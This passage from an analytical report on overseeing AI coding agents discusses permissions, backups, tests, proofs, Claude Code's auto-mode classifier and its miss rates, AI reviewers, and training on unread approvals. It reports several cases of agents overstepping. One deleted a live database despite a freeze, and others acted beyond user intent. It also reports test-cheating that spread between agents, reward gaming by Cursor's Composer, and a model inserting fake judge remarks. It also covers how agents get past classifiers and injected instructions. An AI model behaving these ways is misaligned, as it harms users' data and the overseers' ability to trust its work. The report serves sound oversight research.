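Sandboxes take a lot of maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. This gives people a reason to grant broad permissions instead. Permission rules tend to accumulate, because adding one ends an interruption immediately and keeping old ones causes no visible trouble. Anthropic says many users set up blanket rules for convenience, though its June 2026 figures on standing rules don't show how fast they build up. Switching on auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but Anthropic concedes that its list of dangerous rules will always be incomplete.

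Agents can also gain unintended access through old systems. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes an accident at Google. Boonstra had asked an agent to create a button, with automatic approval switched on. The agent clicked the new button and connected to an outdated email agent that had no safeguards, and fifty colleagues received false emails. Boonstra's remedies included software that checks permission before any tool runs, and the team also removed its outdated agents.

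An organisation could make permissions expire after a month without use, which doesn't require anyone to review them. Asking users to renew permissions would be less effective, because a renewal request is one more prompt they can approve without reading.

### Reversible actions and backups

Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of actions that an agent may take at full speed without asking. An accountable person decides beforehand which actions it includes, and the organisation must be able to reverse them within a time it can tolerate. Actions outside the envelope wait for approval, and the agent may not take any that cannot wait.

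Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction to freeze changes. A snapshot made it possible to recover the data. Afterwards the vendor separated development data from live data, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Backups cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a leaked password. They also depend on someone noticing the damage in time. If a team keeps nightly snapshots for 30 days and a fault starts corrupting a customer's records 45 days before anyone complains, every remaining snapshot contains the corruption. Auto mode lets Claude edit files inside a project without a check because people can review the edits through version control. Version control also stores earlier versions, so a bad edit is easy to reverse, but someone has to find it first.

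A person has to decide what to copy and how long to keep it. Software can do much of the rest, for example by restoring the latest backup into a sandbox every night and alerting someone only if this fails. The agent should not have permission to delete the backups, because a single mistake could then destroy both the data and its backups.

### Automated tests

An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. A team can run thousands of tests on every change without anyone reading the code. The tests reliably stop changes that break a result someone thought to test, but they let every other change through. For instance, the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues all passed the required checks.

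Other tools look for whole classes of fault. A static analyser examines code without running it, and a fuzzer feeds it large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. Ghanem notes that these tools don't share an AI model's blind spots, but they find only the kinds of fault they were built to find. Neither would detect the fault in a billing function that ignores refunds, because the code runs without errors.

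Tests are less useful when the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests. If it wrongly treats refunds as having no effect on the balance, it will probably enter the wrong balance as the test's expected result. Boonstra's team requires AI-generated tests and lets reviewers approve a pull request on condition that the tests pass, which avoids 12-hour waits between time zones. If the reviewer has not read the change, those tests may be the only check on it.

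Ghanem suggests measuring this problem with a ratio:

*ρ* = (miss rate on the agent's own faults) / (miss rate on faults planted independently)

Suppose a set of tests misses 20% of planted faults but 50% of the agent's own faults. Then *ρ* is 2.5, and the correct value of *m* for the agent's work is 0.5. A team that used only planted faults would set *m* to 0.2 and greatly overestimate how many of the agent's faults its tests catch.

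In an experiment that Ghanem cites, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models between them, write 48 programs from the same specification. The programs often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Running three versions and taking the majority answer reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Majority voting needs no human reader, but it cannot correct the error when most of the versions misread a requirement.

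People's time is therefore best spent on the ambiguous parts of the requirements and on the expected results in the tests. Many public projects seem to do the reverse. Those that Agarwal and colleagues studied skipped review more often when agents changed tests than when they fixed bugs. A team could prevent this by blocking agents from changing existing tests, so that a person has to make any change to an expected result.

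### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can cover every possible input, not only the ones someone chose to test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the user writes both a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the previous ones. If the kernel works correctly, nobody has to read the proof to know the statement is true.

Someone still has to read the statement being proved. An agent could prove that a billing function always returns the sum of a member's charges, but a function that ignores refunds would satisfy that statement. Proofs about software also rest on assumptions about the hardware and the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine.

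Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to illustrate the problem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version that looks right is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement, but it has no valid proof, so the mistake would be discovered. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean may then accept a proof of the wrong statement.

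The kernel can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found many in Lean and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI models became good at finding such bugs. Breitner had not seen an agent try to exploit one unless someone had asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several independently written checkers, and one public collection now has 36. Breitner also built a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. Mathematicians used it in November 2026 to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

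### OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal model wrote on 372 open problems in mathematics. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said the release included Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Proof checkers are very good at catching this type of mistake because a step with the wrong sign normally doesn't follow from the one before.

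Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete Lean certificates for 42% of the results on October 10. They also reported repairs to 14 other proofs, and they consider such repairs normal for new mathematics. At that point nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A month later, Xena reported that in about 38 of the 290 cases with Lean code, or 13%, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not checked that claim. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did. Xena had no reason to expect the other statements to be wrong, but nobody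 had checked them systematically.

The work needed to check a formal statement varies enormously. Leech and colleagues describe a result about the Riemann zeta function whose paper is 199 pages long and whose formal statement is nine lines, which use a standard definition from Lean's mathematics library. Someone who knows Lean could check those lines quickly. The statement in the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. The relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the proof succeeds, since many mistakes in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

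Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code for Fermat's Last Theorem, Xena's author tried to check it at home, using a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to vouch for the result. Anthropic then provided temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, on which the code compiled.

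### Staged release with automatic rollback

Some faults appear only when a system is in use. In a staged release, a new version first handles a small share of the work, perhaps 1%, while the old version handles the rest. Software compares the two on measures such as errors and response time. If the new version does worse than a set limit, the software switches everything back to the old one. Otherwise, it gradually increases the new version's share.

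Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them, or 10,000, to the new version. If the old version fails on 0.1% of requests and the new one on 0.3%, the software should count about 30 failures in a day instead of 10, which is a clear enough difference to act on. But if a new fault affects one request in 100,000, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear at all on the first day. It would take about 300,000 requests, or 30 days at this stage, to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

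Staged release also misses faults that the chosen measures do not detect. A leap-year fault released in March would cause no errors until the next leap day, and a billing function that ignores refunds may never produce an error. Rollback restores the old code but does not repair records that the new version has already changed.

People have to choose the measures and limits, and investigate each rollback. A limit that is too strict will cause many false alarms, which people may learn to dismiss.

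### The conformal method

Similar feedback can control an agent's individual actions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, May 2026) proposes a method that makes an agent more cautious after harm and less cautious after safe actions. The method uses *conformal decision theory*, which provides guarantees about long-run error rates without assuming that future cases will resemble past ones.

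At each step, the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback such as doing nothing. A set of overseers then scores the actions. These overseers can be any programs that produce a number, from a simple rule to an AI model. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of the fallback. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

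*U* − *λ*Δ

where *U* is the agent's own rating of the action and *λ* is the level of caution. After the action, the system receives a loss *ℓ* between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm. It then updates the level of caution:

new *λ* = *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*)

Here *α* is the average loss the operator will accept, and *η* controls the size of each adjustment. With *α* at 5% and *η* at 0.1, an action with a loss of 1 raises *λ* by 0.095, and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005.

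Let *G* be the difference between the starting level of caution and the level at which the agent always takes the fallback. After *n* actions,

average loss ≤ *α* + (*G*/*η* + 1)/*n*

This follows from the update rule. Loss above the target raises *λ*, but once *λ* reaches the level at which the agent always takes the harmless fallback, it cannot rise further. The total excess loss therefore cannot exceed *G*/*η* + 1. If *G* is 1 in this example, the limit is 11. The average loss could be as high as 16% after 100 actions, but no higher than 5.11% after 10,000.

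The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it has conditions:

- A fallback that causes no loss is always available.
- At least one overseer scores every other action differently from the fallback. If all the scores were the same, no level of caution would rule the action out.
- The numbers of possible situations and actions are finite.
- The system learns the true loss after each action.

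Overman and Bayati show that the last condition can be relaxed somewhat. If reports arrive up to *D* steps late, the bound rises by *D*/*n*. Random errors in the reports matter less over time if they average to zero, but the effect of a consistent bias does not fade.

The method therefore needs no labelled data before deployment, but it needs a report on each action's outcome. If a person provides these reports, the method is vulnerable to disengagement. In the example above, someone who reports "no harm" every time without looking would lower *λ* from 1 to 0 in 200 actions, after which the overseers' scores would have no effect. Automatic measures of harm avoid this problem, but only for the harm they detect.

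Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each, an agent wrote three solutions, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. This version relied on ten copies of a weaker AI model to score the solutions. With a 5% target, the method chose a flawed solution in exactly 5% of cases, compared with 55% when it always took the most thorough one.

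The agent also lost much of its usefulness. The method solved 14.3% of the problems, while the simplest solution, which served as the fallback, solved 12% and the most thorough solved 29%. The result also depended on perfect reports, which were possible because the researchers knew where they had put the flaws. The agent lost much less usefulness in a text-based game. With a 15% target, its violation rate was 12.7% instead of 21.5%, and it scored about as well as without any restriction.

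The method limits an average, so it is poorly suited to preventing rare disasters, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. With a 1% target, an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could cause serious harm 100 times a day without exceeding the target.

### How much attention each safeguard needs

The table orders the safeguards from least to most recurring human attention. The order is a judgement based on what each one requires, because nobody has measured them side by side. The order also depends on the type of work. A proof that software keeps a fixed property needs little attention after someone has checked the statement, but every new mathematical theorem has a new statement that someone must read. The conformal method would move up several places if software could reliably report the harm.

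| Safeguard | Attention it keeps needing | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Deciding what to copy when systems change; responding to failed restores | New data may have no backup |
| Proof of a fixed property | Rereading the statement when requirements change | The proof still passes but covers an outdated requirement |
| Permissions and isolation | A decision for each new tool or password | Old access stays open, or people grant broad access to avoid delays |
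| Staged release | Choosing measures for new features; investigating rollbacks | Faults that the measures miss reach everyone |
| Automated tests | Working out the expected results for each new feature | The agent's misunderstandings become the expected results |
| Conformal method with human reports | A judgement about the outcome of every action | The level of caution falls until the overseers' scores have no effect |

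## Using AI reviewers and checking their work

Permissions and tests don't take into account what the user wanted. A permission to delete a folder applies even in a session where deleting it would do serious harm. An AI reviewer, a second AI system that checks the first one's actions or output, can compare each action with the user's instructions without getting tired. It does make mistakes, so people still have to check it, but this takes far less attention than checking every action.

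### How auto mode checks an action

Claude Code's auto mode lets many actions run without review, including reading files and editing project files. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project mostly go to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier actions. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It removes the results because a file or web page may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns the agent. But without this information, the classifier often can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the agent may have looked it up or made it up.

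Anthropic tried other designs, but a classifier that also received the explanations and results did worse on real cases in which an agent had overstepped. A classifier that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things the user had clearly asked for. Anthropic has since given its classifier a few more facts it needs, such as whether a command would discard unsaved changes and whether an upload's destination is public.

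More than 20 default rules specify what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review of shared systems. If a rule applies, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, and anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised. For example, a user who types "cancel my job" has not authorised the agent to cancel whichever job has the most similar name.

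The check has a fast first stage that gives a yes or no and errs towards blocking. A second stage then reasons about only the actions the first one blocks and makes the final decision. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, while the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage blocked. On 52 real cases of overstepping, adding it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

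### When the decision returns to a person

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, normally without interrupting the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. If the agent is running unattended, the session ends instead.

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 harmless actions would produce 20 blocks, so people should get few needless escalations. The limit also lets an agent try several times to reach the same goal. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, an agent that made three attempts would succeed at least once 43% of the time. Similar attempts tend to get similar verdicts, so the real figure is probably lower, but the miss rate for a single action still understates the risk from a persistent agent.

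A more basic weakness of the fallback is that it presents the most doubtful cases through the same kind of approval prompt that most of Anthropic's paid testers accepted. An organisation could instead end the session, or send the case to someone who has time set aside for it. Auto mode is stricter about data leaks, which Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

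### Published error rates

The published miss rates come from different versions of the classifier and very different test material.

| Test material | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements to the classifier | 7% |

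The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use but the least certain. It is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The sample therefore excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be more likely to miss.

Apollo, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some with Anthropic, which used them to improve the classifier, and kept the rest secret. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic did more than fit the classifier to the examples it was shown.

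In another test, Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts worked against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% worked on average against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the models themselves provided nearly all of the protection. The attacks targeted an older Claude model, and an attacker who adapted them might do better. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

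### Harm in flagged sessions

Serious, unrequested harm occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval, so auto mode seems to more than halve such harm. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale, about the level of deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every severity level tested.

But these are shares of the sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, not of all sessions. Suppose 63 out of 100,000 sessions in each mode cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 63. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those run longer and contain more unusual activity, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The bias could also go the other way if people use auto mode for riskier work. The total number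 of sessions and flags in each mode would help to show whether the comparison is biased, but Anthropic has not given them.

The sessions came only from accounts that agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and those users may not be typical. Anthropic also benefits commercially if people trust auto mode, because agents can then work longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who use the mode produce about 25% more pull requests. But it also published the unflattering 17% miss rate and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Tests like Apollo's, with cases Anthropic could not see in advance, deserve more weight than Anthropic's analysis of flagged sessions.

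### AI code reviewers and merge rates

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) studied AI agents' pull requests that had received review comments but no formal verdict. Projects merged 45% of the 281 that only automated reviewers had commented on, and 68% of the 1,176 that only humans had commented on. They closed 35% of the first group and 22% of the second without merging them, and the rest were still open. The paper concludes that AI reviewers cannot effectively replace human ones.

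That conclusion may be right, but a merge rate does not measure the quality of a review. Suppose 30 out of 100 pull requests are faulty. With a perfect reviewer, the project merges the other 70. It also merges 70 if the reviewer blocks 30 sound pull requests and approves all the faulty ones, and it merges all 100 if the reviewer approves everything.

The two groups of pull requests probably also differed before anyone reviewed them. Maintainers are more likely to comment on a change they want, while an unwanted one may attract only automated comments before the project closes it. In that case, the lack of human comments would reflect low interest rather than cause the change to fail. Chowdhury and Ferdous warn that the correlation does not establish a cause.

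They also examined the automated comments on the 98 pull requests that projects had closed. In 60% of these, at most about 30% of the comments raised a substantial problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. But they did not examine comments on merged pull requests, which may have had just as many trivial ones, so the result does not show that trivial comments led projects to abandon the pull requests. The most common reviewer among the 98 was a security scanner, not a general-purpose AI reviewer.

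How often developers act on comments is a somewhat better measure. Chowdhury and Ferdous cite an earlier analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of comments from AI reviewers. A team that wants to know how many faults its AI reviewer catches still has to test it on known faults.

### The argument that human code review is redundant

Monperrus, in *The End of Code Review*, argues that organisations should stop requiring people to review routine code. The argument, from a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, has three parts:

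1. AI agents can meet every goal of code review at lower cost. They can find defects, enforce standards and explain changes to the team.
2. Having AI write the code while people review it is a dead end. People approve plausible code without real scrutiny, and the queue grows as fast as the agents' output.
3. Human review of most routine changes now costs more than it is worth. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on it.

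Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer. For everything else, one agent would review another's work, and a person would step in only if the agents were uncertain or the risk passed a set limit.

The evidence on approval prompts supports the second claim well, and the decline in review comments supports it less directly. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* points out that reviewers can often spot a human programmer's mistake by thinking differently, whereas a model produces code that looks plausible even when it is wrong.

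The first claim has less support. Much of Monperrus's evidence is that agents can resolve most of the real software issues in the SWE-bench benchmark. This shows that they can write code that passes tests, but a reviewer has to find faults in code that passes them. The cited studies of AI reviewers are several years old, and current models probably do better. Monperrus says a controlled comparison of how well agents and people find known defects still needs to be done, and accepts that until then, claims about which is better rest on indirect evidence.

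The third claim depends on how many faults a person would catch that the AI reviewer misses. Let *m* be the share of faults the AI reviewer misses and *h* the chance that a person catches one of those. With *p*, *L* and *k* again standing for the chance of a fault, the loss it causes and the cost of a review, adding the person pays if

*p* × *m* × *h* × *L* > *k*

In the earlier example of a payment system, 2% of changes were faulty, each missed fault cost $50,000 and a review cost $20. Suppose an AI reviewer now misses 10% of the faults. If a person catches 70% of those, a human review saves $70 on average and is worth doing. If the person catches only 5%, about the rate at which testers refused the commands that auto mode missed, the review saves $5, which is less than it costs. For the internal tools, where 1% of changes were faulty and a fault cost $1,000, a review saves less than a dollar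 at either rate. Monperrus is therefore probably right about low-risk code, but whether people should review the payment system's changes depends on *h*, which few teams have measured.

Some of the best objections to ending human code review concern what would replace it. In Monperrus's scheme, people approve a structured summary of what the agents agreed. They could approve these summaries without reading them, as easily as they approve unread code, and the agents' explanations inform the team only if someone reads them. Monperrus also concedes that text hidden in submitted code could manipulate an AI reviewer, a weakness that human reviewers do not share and that no defence fully removes.

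In another reply, Ghanem argues that people must still decide what a system should do, be accountable for it and be able to halt it. On accountability, Monperrus notes that automated tests already block releases without a named person responsible for each verdict. The two disagree less than the title *The End of Code Review* suggests, since neither requires a person to approve every change.

### Why reviewers miss the same faults

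To deal with missed faults, Monperrus proposes running several independent agents and requiring them to agree. This helps only to the extent that the agents miss different faults, and the same is true of combining an AI reviewer with a person. For instance, Anthropic's paid testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have been expected to catch about 16, though the true size of that gap is uncertain.

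Misses can coincide even if two reviewers have nothing in common, because some faults are hard for everyone. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee described this effect in 1985 for programs that separate teams had written. In an invented example, half of all faults are obvious and half are subtle:

| | Obvious faults | Subtle faults | All faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer misses | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| Person misses | 30% | 90% | 60% |
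| Both miss | 1.5% | 31.5% | 16.5% |

The share of faults that get past both reviewers is 16.5%, higher than the 12% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The difference of 4.5 percentage points is the *covariance* of the two miss rates, which measures how much they rise and fall together.

Using the same model to write and review work can make this worse. If a model tends to overlook refunds when it writes billing code, a reviewer built on the same model may overlook them too. Auto mode uses a Claude model as a classifier to check Claude's actions. Hiding the agent's explanations from the classifier stops the agent from using them to persuade it, but the two models may still overlook the same problems because of their training.

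An AI reviewer from another company may help less than expected, because companies train their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs from 12 models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Ghanem also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

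A team can measure the problem with the ratio *ρ* from the previous section, the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's own faults divided by its miss rate on faults planted independently. A high ratio may mean only that the agent's faults are harder to spot than the planted ones. To check this, the team can test a reviewer built on a different model on the same two sets. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20% of planted faults and 50% of the agent's, a ratio of 2.5, while the second misses 20% and 30%, a ratio of 1.5. Part of the first ratio then probably reflects difficulty, and the model the first reviewer shares with the agent may explain the rest.

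Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault, since a reviewer could be independent of the author on memory errors but not on access-control errors. The team should measure the ratios again whenever either model changes.

### Cheating that spreads through a team

An AI reviewer can judge nearly every piece of work correctly and still fail to stop cheating from spreading through a team of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. Vaid forbade them to tailor code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

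When Vaid added an AI reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The reviewer ran on the same model as the other agents, so a reviewer can catch cheating by agents that share its model, at least when the cheat is obvious. But the rejected code stayed in the team's shared record, where other agents could see how to pass the test. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, 59 cheated as well. Removing rejected code from the record might prevent the copying, although Vaid did not test this.

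Correcting a mistaken approval afterwards only partly worked. A note that an audit had reversed the approval reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest agent also worked better before approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not mark the cheat as approved, compared with 82% if it did. Reviewers should therefore finish checking a piece of work before other agents can see it.

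These rates may not apply to ordinary projects, where agents can usually complete the task honestly. Most of the experiments also used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

### Agents that leave safety to each other

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both on the test data. Programs from a team of one manager agent and eight coding agents usually caught fewer cases than programs from a single agent. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, and about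 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Requiring a reviewer agent to approve each part did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of overall safety, with permission to change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for the whole team.

Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, and the researchers attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility. The gap fell to 4 points after they controlled for whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although this kind of analysis cannot prove that they caused it. They explained the results less clearly in a second task, building a news recommender. The study covered only Claude models,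 but it suggests that an organisation with an AI reviewer on every pull request should also make one agent responsible for testing the assembled system.

### METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic also monitors the agents its own staff use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers automated monitoring after an agent acts, as well as code reviews and classifiers that can block an action beforehand. Anthropic uses these safeguards as part of its argument that *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, is unlikely to lead to catastrophic harm.

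METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this case in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

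METR did not test the monitoring itself. Its review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR's conclusions did not change. The findings are a good reason not to rely only on a company's published evidence about its AI reviewers. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, the monitoring will have to improve as the models become more capable.

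### How to check an AI reviewer

An organisation can check an AI reviewer by testing it on work with known faults, having people audit its reviews, and comparing its judgements with records of what happened later. The steps below combine methods from several sources, and nobody has tested them as a complete programme.

1. *Test it on known faults.* Include past incidents, planted errors and faults that the agent itself produced, along with sound work to measure false alarms. Keep some cases secret from the people who adjust the reviewer, as Apollo did. Also repeat some with irrelevant changes, such as renamed variables. Ghanem cites a study in which trivial renaming reversed GPT-4's verdict on security flaws in about one case in six. Newer models may be steadier, but this is cheap to check. Run the whole test again after any change to the reviewer's model or instructions.

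2. *Have people audit a sample of its approvals.* At five minutes each, auditing 200 out of 10,000 approvals takes about 17 hours, compared with more than 800 hours to review them all. If 0.2% of approvals are wrong, however, a random sample of 200 has only a 33% chance of containing even one. Most of the sample should therefore come from high-risk work, with a smaller random part from everything else. Auditors should record their own verdict before they see the reviewer's reasons, and a few planted errors will show whether they are reading the work. They should also look at some blocked items, because frequent false alarms give users a reason to switch the reviewer off.

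3. *Track outcomes.* Record which version of the reviewer approved each item, and link later bugs, rollbacks and incidents to that approval. Monperrus proposes measuring the *escape rate*, the share of defects that reach users despite the reviewer's approval. Faults that nobody has discovered make this rate look too low, so a good result is only weak evidence until the code has been in use for some time. Add every escaped fault to the tests in the first step.

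4. *Decide in advance what a bad result will change.* For example, if the reviewer misses more than 5% of known faults in payment code, it could lose the power to approve such code until it passes a new test. Someone who does not depend on the faster approvals should set the limit and have the authority to enforce it.

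## Keeping unread approvals out of training

When developers train an AI system on people's approvals, an approval that someone gave without reading counts as evidence that the work was good.

### How an approval becomes a reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a common way to train language models on people's judgements, a rating passes through several stages:

1. The model writes answers, and people rate them or choose the better of two.
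2. Developers train a reward model to predict those judgements.
3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

In the process Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the last two stages repeat many times, so careless ratings in the first stage influence the scores of answers that nobody has seen.

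Some developers skip the reward model and use people's behaviour as the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, an open-source recipe for training a code-completion tool, records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if the user does something else or waits ten seconds. Neither record shows whether the user read the suggestion.

### Coding tools trained on users' responses

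Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, described a commercial version in September 2025. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified example of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If *a* is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

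0.75*a* − 0.25(1 − *a*) = *a* − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when users are at least 25% likely to accept it. After this training, it made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It had probably learned to hold back weak suggestions, but acceptance does not show that the code was correct. If users accepted a quarter of all suggestions unread, the model would lose no reward on average by making even worthless ones. Tab suggestions are usually short and appear where the user is already looking, so people may well read most of them. They are less likely to read all of an agent's changes to six files.

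In March 2026, Cursor reported using a similar method for its coding agent, Composer (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). The company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a comparison between versions, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

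Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor noticed this while monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward.

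Both tricks exploited how Cursor calculated the reward, so they are not evidence that Composer took advantage of inattentive users. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that each attempt in effect becomes a bug report, but this only happens when somebody notices the cheating.

### The feedback loop and the evidence for it

Mitchell and colleagues describe how overseers' inattention could reinforce itself. A tired overseer approves work because the explanation is fluent. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Because such work looks finished, overseers inspect it even less, and their next approvals are less reliable still. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval that no longer depends on whether the work is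 right.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and the evidence for its parts is uneven. *Machine Bullshit* (2025), a study of misleading language, supports the claim about training. It found that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. On one set of tasks, the model also produced more of all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including unverified claims and empty rhetoric.

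The closest thing to a demonstration that training can reduce inspection comes from an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, which stayed fixed, as the reward. As training went on, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, and its verdicts became less accurate. The trained model had learned to write authoritatively and to insert remarks that pretended to come from the judge or another participant. It did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Length is only a rough measure of inspection, and people may not respond as the judge did.

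| Part of the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People approve work they have not inspected | Well supported for approval prompts |
| Developers train on users' responses | Documented at Cursor |
| Training for approval makes work more misleading | Found in some experiments |
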